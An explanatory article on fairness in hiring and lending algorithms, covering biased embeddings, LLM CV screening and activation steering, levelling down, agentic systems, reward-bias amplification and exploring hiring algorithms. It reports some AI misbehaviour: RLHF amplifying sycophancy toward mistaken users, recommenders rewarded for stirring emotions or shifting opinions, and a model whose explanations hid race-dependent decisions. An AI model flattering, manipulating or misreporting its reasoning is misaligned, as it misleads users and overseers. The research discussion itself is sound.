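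Developers often convert text into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent its meaning, before giving it to a model. Researchers found that a model could identify an applicant's gender from these embeddings with an accuracy score of 99.6%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. It still scored 81.3% after they removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues. When they trained models on the most biased embeddings, almost no women were left in the top 20% of applicants, and the true quality of that top 20% also fell.

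The researchers worked with admissions staff to list 396 things that officers consider relevant, such as grades, courses and work experience. Language models from the GPT-5 series rated every application on each item. Models trained on these ratings could barely identify gender (61.7%), and changing an application's apparent gender had almost no effect on their predictions. At every level of bias, the group they selected was the most gender-balanced and had the highest true scores.

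The models with full embeddings predicted the biased labels more accurately, but the rubric models predicted the true scores better. The researchers also tried making the embeddings uncorrelated with gender. This pushed admissions towards demographic parity even where the applicants differed in relevant ways, and the group it selected had lower scores than the group selected by the rubric model.

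The study tested artificial bias in data from one programme, and the officers' real scores may also have been biased. A rubric also can't correct bias about something it includes. When the researchers simulated an unfair preference for economics, business and engineering degrees, the rubric model learned that preference and the quality of the selected group declined.

Isley and colleagues offer another explanation for the bias in Amazon's recruiting tool, which is usually blamed on biased hiring records. A model can also learn to use gender as a proxy for relevant facts missing from its features. In their own data, a model trained on the true scores slightly favoured women, probably for this reason.

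### Language models that screen applicants

Employers can also ask a large language model to read applications without training it on their past decisions. An obvious correction is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of principles. They gave the models CVs that differed only in the name and compared how often each version got an interview.

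The instructions worked in simple tests, where the gaps were close to zero. The researchers made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The differences in interview rates then rose to as much as 12 percentage points. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

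The cause of the gaps is unclear. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description did not shrink them. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the bias either. The researchers examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

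Karvonen and Marks therefore changed the models internally. A language model represents each piece of text as lists of numbers called activations, and differences in race or gender tend to shift these in a consistent direction. The correction has four steps:

1. Run the model on examples that differ in race or gender, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction that separates the groups, after adjusting for how much each number normally varies.
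3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction.
4. While the model reads an application, move every activation to the midpoint along that direction and leave the rest unchanged.

If u is the direction (with length 1), b the midpoint and v an activation, the new activation is:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far v lies along the direction. If the two groups average 4 and 2, the correction sets every candidate's value to the midpoint, 3.

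This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the directions using unrelated examples that stated race and gender explicitly. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by at most 0.5 points for two models, 1.1 for a third and 3.7 for the smallest, Gemma-3 12B.

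The method requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could test it only on open models. An employer that uses a closed commercial model would have to rely on the developer to apply it. The prompts did not include detailed job descriptions, and the study compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have larger or smaller gaps.

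### Closing a gap by making people worse off

Levelling down means closing a gap between groups by harming the better-off group without helping the other. Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues have made it a central criticism of fairness methods.

In the threshold example, the employer could raise group A's threshold to 0.7 instead of lowering group B's. Group A's true positive rate would fall from 70% to 40%, close to group B's 41%, and the employer would make 1,365 correct decisions, the same number as when it lowered group B's threshold. Someone who looked only at the gap and the accuracy could not tell that lowering group B's threshold accepts 100 more good candidates from group B, while raising group A's rejects 150 good candidates from group A that the employer would otherwise have accepted.

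Software that searches for the most accurate way to meet equalised odds would level down. The most accurate rule gives both groups a true positive rate of 41% and a false positive rate of 12%, and makes about 1,361 correct decisions. The version in the table, which keeps both true positive rates at 70%, makes 1,338.

There is also evidence of levelling down in real data. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites a study of image models in which fairness methods narrowed gaps between groups by worsening performance for all of them. In Hardt and colleagues' credit data, equalised odds made loans slightly harder to get for people of all races who would have repaid them.

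Hardt and colleagues accept that equalised odds predicts everyone's outcomes only as well as those of the group that is hardest to predict, but they argue that this gives institutions a reason to improve their predictions. If a lender can't predict repayment well for a small group, an ordinary rule lets the harm from its errors fall on that group. Under equalised odds, the lender loses profit instead, which it can recover by collecting better data. This is a reasonable defence if the lender can and does respond, but until then the poor predictions harm borrowers too.

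Allowing a small difference in error rates between groups can also help. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, a tolerance of 5 percentage points removed the need for random decisions. A developer can also set a minimum true positive rate for every group, or forbid corrections that reduce any group's rate. These conditions are harder to meet when the number of places is fixed, because accepting more people from one group then means accepting fewer from another.

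### Is comparing groups the wrong approach?

Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues more broadly in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026) that the field pays too much attention to how groups fare relative to each other. Even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, it could still be wrong to jail people for crimes they might commit.

Hiring software is one of Narayanan's main examples. Vendors advertise that their products passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. One video interview tool gave the same applicant a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf or glasses to the video. A tool that scores people almost at random could pass a bias audit and still waste applicants' time and deny them a fair assessment. Narayanan calls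 fairness corrections to such tools "a bandage for a bandage", because the tools cover up a hiring process that doesn't work.

He also argues that a score's statistical properties are a poor guide to what happens to people. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Adjusting the scores' error rates would not have addressed this difference.

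Other problems need a right of appeal, especially when governments use software to accuse people of welfare fraud. Some problems are political. In 2016, for example, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Narayanan says that no fairness formula can determine how far a company should go to offset historical inequality, and that this is a question for public debate.

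This criticism is convincing for tools that nobody has shown to work, but comparing groups can also expose a faulty tool. A racial gap led Obermeyer and colleagues to the hospital algorithm's flawed target, which they changed instead of adjusting the scores until the groups looked equal.

Narayanan concedes that public pressure over discrimination has led some companies and police forces to change or abandon their systems. He also says it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform. Hardt and colleagues recommend equalised odds as a way to find problems that need further investigation, not as proof that a system is fair. They say an institution should adjust thresholds only when it can no longer get better features or more data.

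## Why pursuing a goal could worsen or correct historical bias

The corrections described so far change a predictive model or the rule that turns its estimates into decisions. Other systems choose actions themselves and learn from the results. For example, a hiring system might pick people to interview, record how the new employees perform, and adjust its choices to get more good hires. This gives it new ways to worsen or correct historical bias.

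### Degrees of goal-directedness

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They list four features that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out the steps.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a person intervening.
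- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or on predictions about the distant future.

WebGPT, a language model that can browse the web, is more agentic than a search engine because it does part of the work of compiling a literature review when given only a topic. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the text.

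The table places four kinds of system on this scale. A reinforcement learner tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward, a numerical score for the results. A language-model agent is a large language model that carries out tasks, often in several steps and with tools such as a browser.

| System | Left unspecified | Acts without a person | Goal-directedness | Plans ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
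| Credit score | Very little | No, if a loan officer decides | Low: it estimates repayment but does nothing to bring it about | No |
| Hiring algorithm that explores | Whom to try | Partly | Medium: it picks people to get more good hires | A little: it accepts some risk now to choose better later |
| Reinforcement learner that sets credit limits | The whole lending rule | Usually | High: training maximises its total reward | Yes |
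| Language-model agent that recruits | Most of the steps | Depends on its tools | Varies with its training and instructions | Often |

Agents do not always have more direct impact than other software. For example, a language-model agent that drafts a shortlist for a recruiter has less direct impact than software that sets credit limits automatically. Chan and colleagues stress that even a highly agentic system does not take over responsibility from the people who build and use it.

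*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of the third feature: how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain objective than by assuming that it acts at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. The paper proves that a system always scores 0 for an objective it cannot affect. By this measure, a credit score that nobody acts on is not directed at repayment, however well it predicts repayment.

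Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective, because the result depends on how the observer describes the goal. The mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. The same ambiguity matters in hiring, where "hire people who do well" and "hire people whom managers rate highly" lead to the same choices until managers rate one group unfairly. In most of the systems considered here, the designers wrote down the reward, so we know what they were training for, though not always what the system learned.

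### How optimisation magnifies a small tilt

A reward that slightly favours one group can produce a strong preference for it. Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward but penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with, called the reference model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best possible result of this training:

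probability of a response ∝ π_ref × exp(r/β)

Here π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives the response, r is the reward for that response, and β is the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results to add up to 100%. A smaller β means stronger optimisation.

Suppose the model has to recommend one of two equally good candidates, A and B, who belong to different groups. The reference model picks each half the time. But the reward for picking A is 0.2 higher, perhaps because the people whose ratings shaped it slightly preferred A's group. If β is 0.1, A's weight is exp(0.2/0.1) ≈ 7.4 times B's, so the trained model picks A about 88% of the time.

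The table shows how often the trained model picks A at other values of β. In the last two columns, the reference model already picks A 60% of the time.

| β | Even start, reward favours A by 0.2 | 60/40 start, reward favours A by 0.2 | 60/40 start, reward favours B by 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% | 65% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 80% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 92% | 17% |
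| 0.05 | 98% | 99% | 3% |

As β approaches zero, the model always picks the candidate with the higher reward, just as a cut-off turned a 60/40 difference in success rates into all or nothing.

The last column shows that optimisation also magnifies a reward advantage meant to correct bias. An advantage of 0.2 for B removes the original imbalance almost exactly when β is 0.5, but creates a much larger imbalance in the other direction when β is 0.1. At that strength, an advantage of only 0.04 would have removed the original imbalance. A designer correcting a bias through the reward has to match the size of the correction to the strength of the optimisation, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

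Historical bias can also come from the reference model. If raters have no preference between A and B, the two rewards are equal and the trained model keeps the reference model's 60/40 split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes this kind of distortion and its extreme form, "preference collapse". If the reference model never produces B, no reward can make the trained model produce it.

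Researchers have traced this kind of amplification in sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. The work of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, does not concern demographic bias, but their main theorem covers any measurable behaviour. For a behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, it says:

change in the behaviour's share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀)/Z

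Here p is the share of the reference model's responses that show the behaviour, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among those responses, m₀ is the average among the others, and Z is the average among all responses. In the even choice between A and B, with B's reward set to zero, A's share rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × (7.4 − 1)/4.2, or 0.38, from 50% to 88%.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models, which estimate how much people would like a response, favour agreement with a user's mistake. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a correct one, and for each question generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The models gave the agreeing responses a higher average reward for about 30% to 40% of the questions.

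The researchers then had a language model write several new responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they generated more responses, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on questions where agreement earned a higher reward and less often on the rest, so optimisation could increase or reduce sycophancy depending on the reward.

They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop the amplification. In the notation above, it is β × log(m₁/m₀). For the candidates, this is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, the same size as the unfair advantage. They have not tested this penalty in training. Using it against demographic bias would also require a reliable way to detect the biased behaviour, which is harder when no single response is clearly biased.

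### The argument that goals make bias worse

The argument has four premises:

1. The reward is a proxy based on biased records.
2. Stronger optimisation exploits any information about group membership that raises the reward.
3. The system's actions change the data it learns from later.
4. The resulting harm is delayed and hard to see.

If they all hold, a goal-directed system should do more damage than a predictor trained on the same records.

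Biased rewards are easy to find. The reward models used to train language models learn from people's choices between pairs of responses. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) points out that neither these choices nor the usual statistical method for learning from them accounts for fairness between groups, so unfairness can carry over into the finished system. A hiring agent whose reward is the managers' ratings has a similar problem.

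But a predictor trained on those ratings would be biased too, so this premise alone gives no reason to prefer predictors. Some rewards are also better than the old records. For example, whether a borrower repaid is a fact about the borrower, while an old loan decision may also reflect the loan officer's prejudice.

The arithmetic above supports the premise about optimisation, but it also implies that the effect can go either way, which is the best objection. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that training language models to follow human preferences, after their initial training, strengthened weak patterns in their hiring decisions. The models favoured female and Black candidates, the opposite of the historical bias against Black applicants, but penalised disabled candidates.

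More optimisation doesn't always add bias. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared successive versions of one language model, Olmo, and found that age bias in hiring grew when the developers trained it to imitate example answers. The bias hardly changed in the later stages, which optimised for preferences and rewards. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) studied gender bias in the same family of models. Training after the first stage made the models more likely to assume that a person was a woman, whatever the occupation, but stereotypes about which jobs women do persisted.

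A system's decisions can shape later data even when it has no goal. In predictive policing, for example, patrols produce the records that attract more patrols. A system with a goal may also earn more reward by changing people. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls this an instrumental control incentive, which can arise whenever a decision affects something that in turn affects the reward. For example, a recommender system rewarded for clicks may do better by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, because emotional users' clicks are easier to predict.

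Even here, agents differ from predictors in degree. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that simple predictive algorithms, depending on how developers train them, can shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. To remove the incentive to change users' opinions, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions, so that changing those opinions doesn't increase the reward. A lender could do something similar, but this would also remove any incentive for its system to improve borrowers' finances.

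As an example of delayed harm, Chan and colleagues mention evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States, although no single recommendation would have looked important. Stewart's *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification* gives the example of an employer that uses a CV screen, a skills test and an interview, where a protected group passes each stage at 80% of the majority's rate.

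| Stage | Majority pass rate | Protected group's pass rate | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CV screen | 90% | 72% | 80% |
| Skills test | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| Interview | 64% | 51% | 80% |
| All three | 46% | 24% | 51% |

Each stage barely meets the 80 percent rule, but the process as a whole clearly fails it. But three ordinary predictors used in sequence would produce the same numbers, and anyone who compared the original applicants with the final hires would notice the gap. The example is therefore a good reason to audit whole processes, but it provides little evidence about how pursuing a goal affects bias.

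*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a problem that is more specific to agents. In its example, a medical AI has learned the effect of every treatment on its patients, and doctors then want to use it for people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the doctors have observed, but the AI would recommend opposite treatments for the new patients depending on which model it has. Similarly, a hiring agent that treated groups fairly in one office might not do so in another.

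Bellot and colleagues also proved that we cannot infer from an agent's behaviour alone how fair it believes its decisions are. This matters less for an audit, which can compare what actually happened to each group. But auditors can make this comparison only after the agent has made decisions in the new setting, when some people may already have been harmed.

### The argument that goals can correct bias

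Unlike a predictor trained on past hires, an agent has a reason to find out about people whom the employer never hired, if better knowledge will earn it more reward later. Suppose an employer's usual candidates succeed 60% of the time. Graduates of an unfamiliar college might succeed 30% of the time or 70%, and both seem equally likely. The best estimate for these graduates is 50%, so a rule that always hires the people with the highest estimates will never try them.

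Now suppose an agent has 100 places to fill, and ten hires from the college are enough to tell which rate is true. The trial loses one successful hire on average (10 × 0.1). But half the time the agent discovers that these graduates are better and gains nine successful hires over the remaining 90 places, so the average gain is 4.5.

This works only if the agent gets accurate feedback. If managers rate people from the college unfairly, ten more hires will produce ten more unfair ratings, and the agent will become more confident in a false conclusion.

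An agent that plans ahead can also account for later effects that a one-step rule misses. Suppose lending in a neighbourhood that banks used to avoid would lose $100,000 in the first year, then earn $40,000 a year for five years once residents have credit histories. A system that counts only the first year's returns would not lend, while one that counts all six years would lend and make $100,000. If the later earnings were only $15,000 a year, the six-year total would be a loss of $25,000, and neither system would lend. The benefit to residents influences the decision only when it affects the system's reward. A longer horizon also gives the system more opportunity to increase its reward by changing people in ways that are bad for them, as Chan and colleagues warn about recommender systems.

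Another advantage of agents is that they can ask for more evidence. Two applicants may both have a score of 0.5, one because the evidence about her is mixed and the other because her CV contains very little information. A predictor that outputs only this number treats them alike. An agent could ask the second applicant for a work sample before deciding. This could help groups with limited records, but their members would have to do more work to get the same job. And if the extra evidence is a reference from a prejudiced manager, it may make the decision worse.

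The most direct way to correct historical bias is to include disparity in the objective. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds fairness constraints when training the reward model, and proves that a language model trained on the constrained reward is fairer than one trained without the constraints. On American census data about employment, a demographic parity constraint reduced the demographic parity gap from 3.7 percentage points to 0.7, and accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 87.7% for the ordinary model. But the gap in equalised odds stayed at about 11 points, so the usual conflict between fairness measures remains.

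For language models, the method defines a fair reward as one where the reward model matches the raters' choices equally well for every group. If the raters themselves prefer stereotyped answers, a reward model could meet this definition and still pass on the stereotypes.

Lamparth and colleagues object more generally that penalising one bias can push the system towards another. They trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers. The average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on a set of trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training did not reduce accuracy. They also proved that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that has merely moved the problem.

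The experiment did not involve demographic groups, but the same thing could happen in hiring. An agent penalised for a racial gap might rely more on age, or on a feature related to disability, if those also raise its reward. A designer who includes disparity in the objective should therefore measure several disparities in the trained agent's own decisions.

### When the best policy is unfair

Even an agent with a sensible reward can become unfair because of what it can observe. Everitt and colleagues use diagrams to find such cases before anyone builds the system. In their example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. An arrow runs from race to high school, because race affects which school a student attends. Further arrows run from high school to quality of education, and from there to the actual university grade. The model's inputs are each student's high school and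 gender, so arrows run from both to the predicted grade. The reward is accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades.

The prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same for a student whose race or gender had been different, along with everything that follows from it. To see whether the reward encourages unfairness, Everitt and colleagues take two steps:

1. Remove the arrows from any input that gives no useful information. Gender has no effect on grades in this example, so its arrow goes.
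2. Check whether a chain of arrows still leads from a protected attribute to the prediction. Race still leads to high school, and high school to the predicted grade.

Race can therefore have a response incentive, meaning that every optimal policy (every rule that earns the highest possible reward) responds to race. All optimal policies are provably counterfactually unfair exactly when such an incentive exists. In that case better optimisation will not solve the problem, so the designer has to change what the system sees or what it is rewarded for.

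Hiding the high school from the model would remove the incentive in this example, but it would also make the predictions less accurate. Race would then become useful for prediction because it is correlated with the missing school, so a new proxy for race could bring the unfairness back. Some people would also question whether using the school is unfair, since in this example it affects how well students do.

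A model can make unfair predictions even when its labels are fair. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical music course that ends with a fair exam, which men and women pass at equal rates. A model predicts who will pass using only the results of an earlier test that is biased against women. Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. All the high-aptitude men pass the early test, but only 90% of the high-aptitude women do, while 5% of low-aptitude men and women pass it. In the final exam, 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of low-aptitude students pass, regardless of gender.

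The table shows the most accurate predictions, first without and then with gender as an input.

| | Prediction without gender | Women, with gender | Men, with gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the early test | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Failed the early test | 0.095 | 0.136 | 0.050 |
| Average prediction | 0.48 for women, 0.52 for men | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without gender as an input, the model creates a gap of four percentage points that does not exist in the exam results. Some of the women who failed the early test have high aptitude, but none of the men who failed it do, and the model cannot distinguish between the two groups. With gender as an input, the model can adjust for the bias in the test, and the gap disappears.

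Ashurst and colleagues proved that this works generally if training rewards accurate probabilities, because the average prediction for each group then equals the group's average label. So if the labels are unfair, the model will reproduce that. The guarantee fails if the university turns the predictions into yes-or-no decisions. With a cut-off at 0.5, it would accept everyone who passed the early test, which is 47.5% of women and 52.5% of men, whether or not the model is given their gender. Women who passed the early test are also slightly worse off, because they get a slightly lower prediction than before.

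In another of their examples, a model narrows one unfair gap but opens another. Reviewers score maths and statistics degrees equally, at 5, but unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the maths graduates, and women make up 80% of the statistics graduates. A model given only the degree learns to score maths graduates 5.6 and statistics graduates 4.4. The average gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, but the model now penalises everyone with a statistics degree, including the men.

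These diagrams can rule out an incentive for unfairness, but they cannot show that one exists or how strong it is. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random models for each of two diagram conditions under which predictions could widen a gap. The gap grew by more than one percentage point in only 20% of the models for yes-or-no predictions and 16% of those for probabilities. The designer also has to know what causes what, which is difficult with real applicants.

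Everitt and colleagues' results cover a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) develops a framework that could extend this kind of analysis to several agents and decisions, such as a recruiting agent that screens applicants and passes its shortlist to another agent for interviews.

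## Systems that learn by trying people they are unsure about

The agent that tried out ten graduates of an unfamiliar college was exploring, which means choosing an option partly to learn from the result. Exploitation is the opposite, choosing whatever looks best on current evidence. Statisticians call the task of balancing the two a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. In a contextual bandit problem, the gambler also sees some facts about each option before choosing, as an employer reads applications before hiring.

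### A bonus for uncertainty

One common solution is the upper confidence bound rule, which ranks options by an optimistic estimate:

score = estimate + α × uncertainty

The designer chooses α, which sets how much the system explores. Suppose α is 1, and an employer has one interview to offer. One candidate has an estimated chance of success of 0.30 with an uncertainty of 0.02, and another has an estimate of 0.27 with an uncertainty of 0.08. An ordinary predictor would pick the first, but the upper confidence bound rule picks the second because that candidate's score is 0.35 and the first candidate's is 0.32.

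The advantage is temporary. Uncertainty typically halves when the number of observations quadruples. If the employer tries enough similar people to reduce the uncertainty to 0.04, and the estimate stays at 0.27, the second candidate's score falls to 0.31 and the first moves ahead. If those people do better than expected, the estimate rises and candidates like them keep getting interviews without needing the bonus.

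### Hiring as exploration

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) applied this rule to 88,666 job applications that a large American company received between January 2016 and April 2019. The jobs were in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters interviewed 5% of applicants, and about 10% of the interviews led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires.

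The researchers built two algorithms to choose whom to interview. The first was an ordinary predictor, a logistic regression trained on the 2,617 people the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017. It estimated the chance that the company would hire a person after an interview. It wasn't very accurate. Given one person the company had hired and one it had not, it scored the hired person higher 64% of the time.

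The second algorithm started with the same estimates but added a bonus of 1.96 × B, where B measures how unusual an applicant is compared with the people in the training data. Suppose the only feature is whether someone studied theatre, and 50 of 1,000 past interviewees did. The formula then gives theatre graduates a bonus of 0.27 and everyone else 0.01. If 200 had studied theatre, the bonus for theatre graduates would be 0.12. The real algorithm calculated the bonus from all the features at once, including race and sex.

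Both algorithms then processed the applications from January 2018 onwards in rounds of 100, retraining after each round. They had to choose as many people as the recruiters had interviewed. The last column below shows the hiring yield, the estimated share of the chosen people whom the company would hire.

| | Asian | White | Black or Hispanic | Hiring yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | 58% | 29% | 13% | unknown |
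| Recruiters | 57% | 34% | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 56% | 40% | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 43% | 33% | 24.3% | 27% |
| Exploring algorithm, race and sex hidden | 63% | 23% | 14% | slightly lower |
| Ordinary algorithm with a racial quota | 58% | 24% | 19% | about 10% |

The ordinary algorithm more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while the exploring one more than doubled it. Both seem to have been much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. Women made up 34% of the recruiters' choices, 41% of the ordinary algorithm's and 38% of the exploring algorithm's, so their share rose even without exploration.

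Li and colleagues released the first version of the study in 2020, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published the final version in 2026. The headline figures in the accepted article are the same as in their November 2024 draft.

### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

The racial shares are simple counts, but the hiring yields are harder to calculate because the data include no outcome for anyone the recruiters rejected, a problem known as selective labels. The researchers approached it in three ways.

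The researchers began with the people who got interviews. They trained a model to imitate the recruiters' choices, ranked the interviewees by that model's scores and by the exploring algorithm's, and compared the cases where the rankings disagreed. The company hired 17% of the people whom only the exploring algorithm placed in the top half, compared with 6% of those whom only the recruiters' model placed there. These are real outcomes, but they don't show how well the recruiters screened out hopeless applicants before the interviews.

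The yields in the table come from a second method, which gives extra weight to interviewees who resemble the people the recruiters tended to reject. Suppose an algorithm would choose 100 applicants of type X and 100 of type Y. Recruiters interviewed 10 of the Xs, and the company hired 4. They interviewed 50 of the Ys, and the company hired 5. Each interviewed X therefore counts ten times and each interviewed Y twice, which gives a yield of (40 + 10)/200, or 25%. Without the weights, the yield would be 9/60, or 15%.

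This works only if the recruiters had no useful information that is missing from the data. Li and colleagues think this is realistic because recruiters never met the applicants, and the company's software reduced each application to a standard set of facts. Recruiters did see some details that the algorithms were not given, such as an applicant's exact university.

The third method tests that assumption. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could spot hidden talent, applicants selected by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those selected by lenient ones, but they did not.

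The researchers also used these differences to study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned to a lenient recruiter. The company hired an estimated 8.5% of the borderline applicants the exploring algorithm scored high and 6.3% of those it scored low. Black and Hispanic people made up 9.8% of the high scorers and 6.9% of the low scorers. Li and colleagues conclude that following the algorithm in borderline cases would improve both hiring and diversity.

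Both differences are in that direction, but they are small compared with their margins of error. The standard errors for the two hiring rates are 2.6 and 1.2 percentage points, so a gap of 2.2 points could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the ordinary algorithm reduces diversity is stronger. Black and Hispanic people made up 4.5% of its borderline high scorers and 13.9% of its low scorers. The third method therefore supports the assumption behind the 27% figure but does not confirm the figure.

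### Hiding race and sex, or setting a quota

An employer may not be allowed to use race in choosing whom to interview, so the researchers also ran the exploring algorithm without race, ethnicity or sex. The Black and Hispanic share fell from 24.3% to 14% but remained above the recruiters' 9.4%. This result is probably more relevant for many employers. The algorithm could still see features related to race, such as where applicants had studied.

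Removing race from the algorithm's inputs helped Asian applicants most. When race was included, being Asian made an applicant less unusual, because most applicants were Asian, and so reduced the bonus. Without it, their less common educational and work backgrounds made them stand out more. Who benefits from exploration therefore depends on which features the designer includes.

The quota required the ordinary algorithm's selections to match the racial make-up of each round of 100 applicants. With about six interviews per round, this meant choosing one Black or Hispanic person in almost every round, whether that round's candidates were strong or weak. The exploring algorithm could choose several in one round and none in the next. A quota over a whole year would allow the same flexibility, so the low yield is evidence against this design rather than quotas in general.

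### What the result depends on

The most serious limitation is that the algorithms learned to predict the judgments of the company's own interviewers, because "success" meant that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted. In 2018 and 2019, Black and Hispanic people were 9.4% of interviewees, but over the whole period they were under 5% of hires. This could mean that recruiters picked weaker candidates from these groups, as Li and colleagues believe, or that the interviewers were harder on them. Exploration cannot reveal which explanation is right, just as it could not correct the managers' unfair ratings in the college example.

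Li and colleagues acknowledge that interviewers may be biased, and say their results show only whether algorithms can improve the company's decisions by its own standards. They did avoid using a worse label, the recruiters' decisions about whom to interview. They also found that, among people the company hired, those with higher scores from the exploring algorithm were more likely to be promoted, while those the recruiters' model favoured were less likely to get a top performance rating. But the data cover only 233 people for promotions and 180 for ratings, and managers' opinions affect both.

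Some researchers have used labels closer to the work itself. The blog post *Improving AI Hiring* describes a field experiment by Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, who trained a model to predict the productivity of microfinance loan officers.

Another limitation is that the comparison used past data. If the exploring algorithm chose 50 theatre graduates but the recruiters had interviewed only 5 of them, it could learn from only those 5. It would stay uncertain about theatre graduates and keep choosing them for longer than in real use, so the 24.3% may be too high. If the 5 were better than the other 45 in ways the data don't show, the algorithm would overestimate the whole group. Li and colleagues reply to this second concern with their evidence that recruiters could not spot hidden talent.

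Neither algorithm visibly learned anything during the 16 months, so the researchers used simulations to study learning. In one, they gradually raised the quality of Black applicants until the company would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploring algorithm detected the improvement much sooner than the ordinary one. When they lowered the quality of minority applicants instead, the exploring algorithm selected far fewer of them. Interviewers who became more prejudiced would produce the same data as a fall in quality, so the algorithm would probably select fewer minority applicants in that case too.

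The gain in diversity also requires the system to be more uncertain about under-represented applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses on average, and a white applicant with an unusual career could also get a large one. The bonuses shrink as the system gathers data. Li and colleagues say that any increase in diversity from the bonuses will not last if the minority applicants turn out to be weaker by the company's standards.

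There is some historical evidence that temporary exploration can have lasting effects. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Miller, which found that temporary affirmative action led to persistent gains in minority representation.

### Who bears the cost of exploration

In hiring, the person the system is unsure about gets an interview, which is usually a benefit. The applicants who would otherwise have been interviewed lose out, and so does the employer if the interviews yield fewer hires. In medicine, by contrast, a patient may receive a worse treatment so that doctors can learn something that helps later patients.

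*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) showed that this burden can fall on a minority because of how the majority behaves. In its example, an app recommends routes across two bridges to 10,000 drivers. The 9,500 majority drivers can use only the top bridge. Of the 500 minority drivers, 475 can use only the bottom bridge and 25 can use either.

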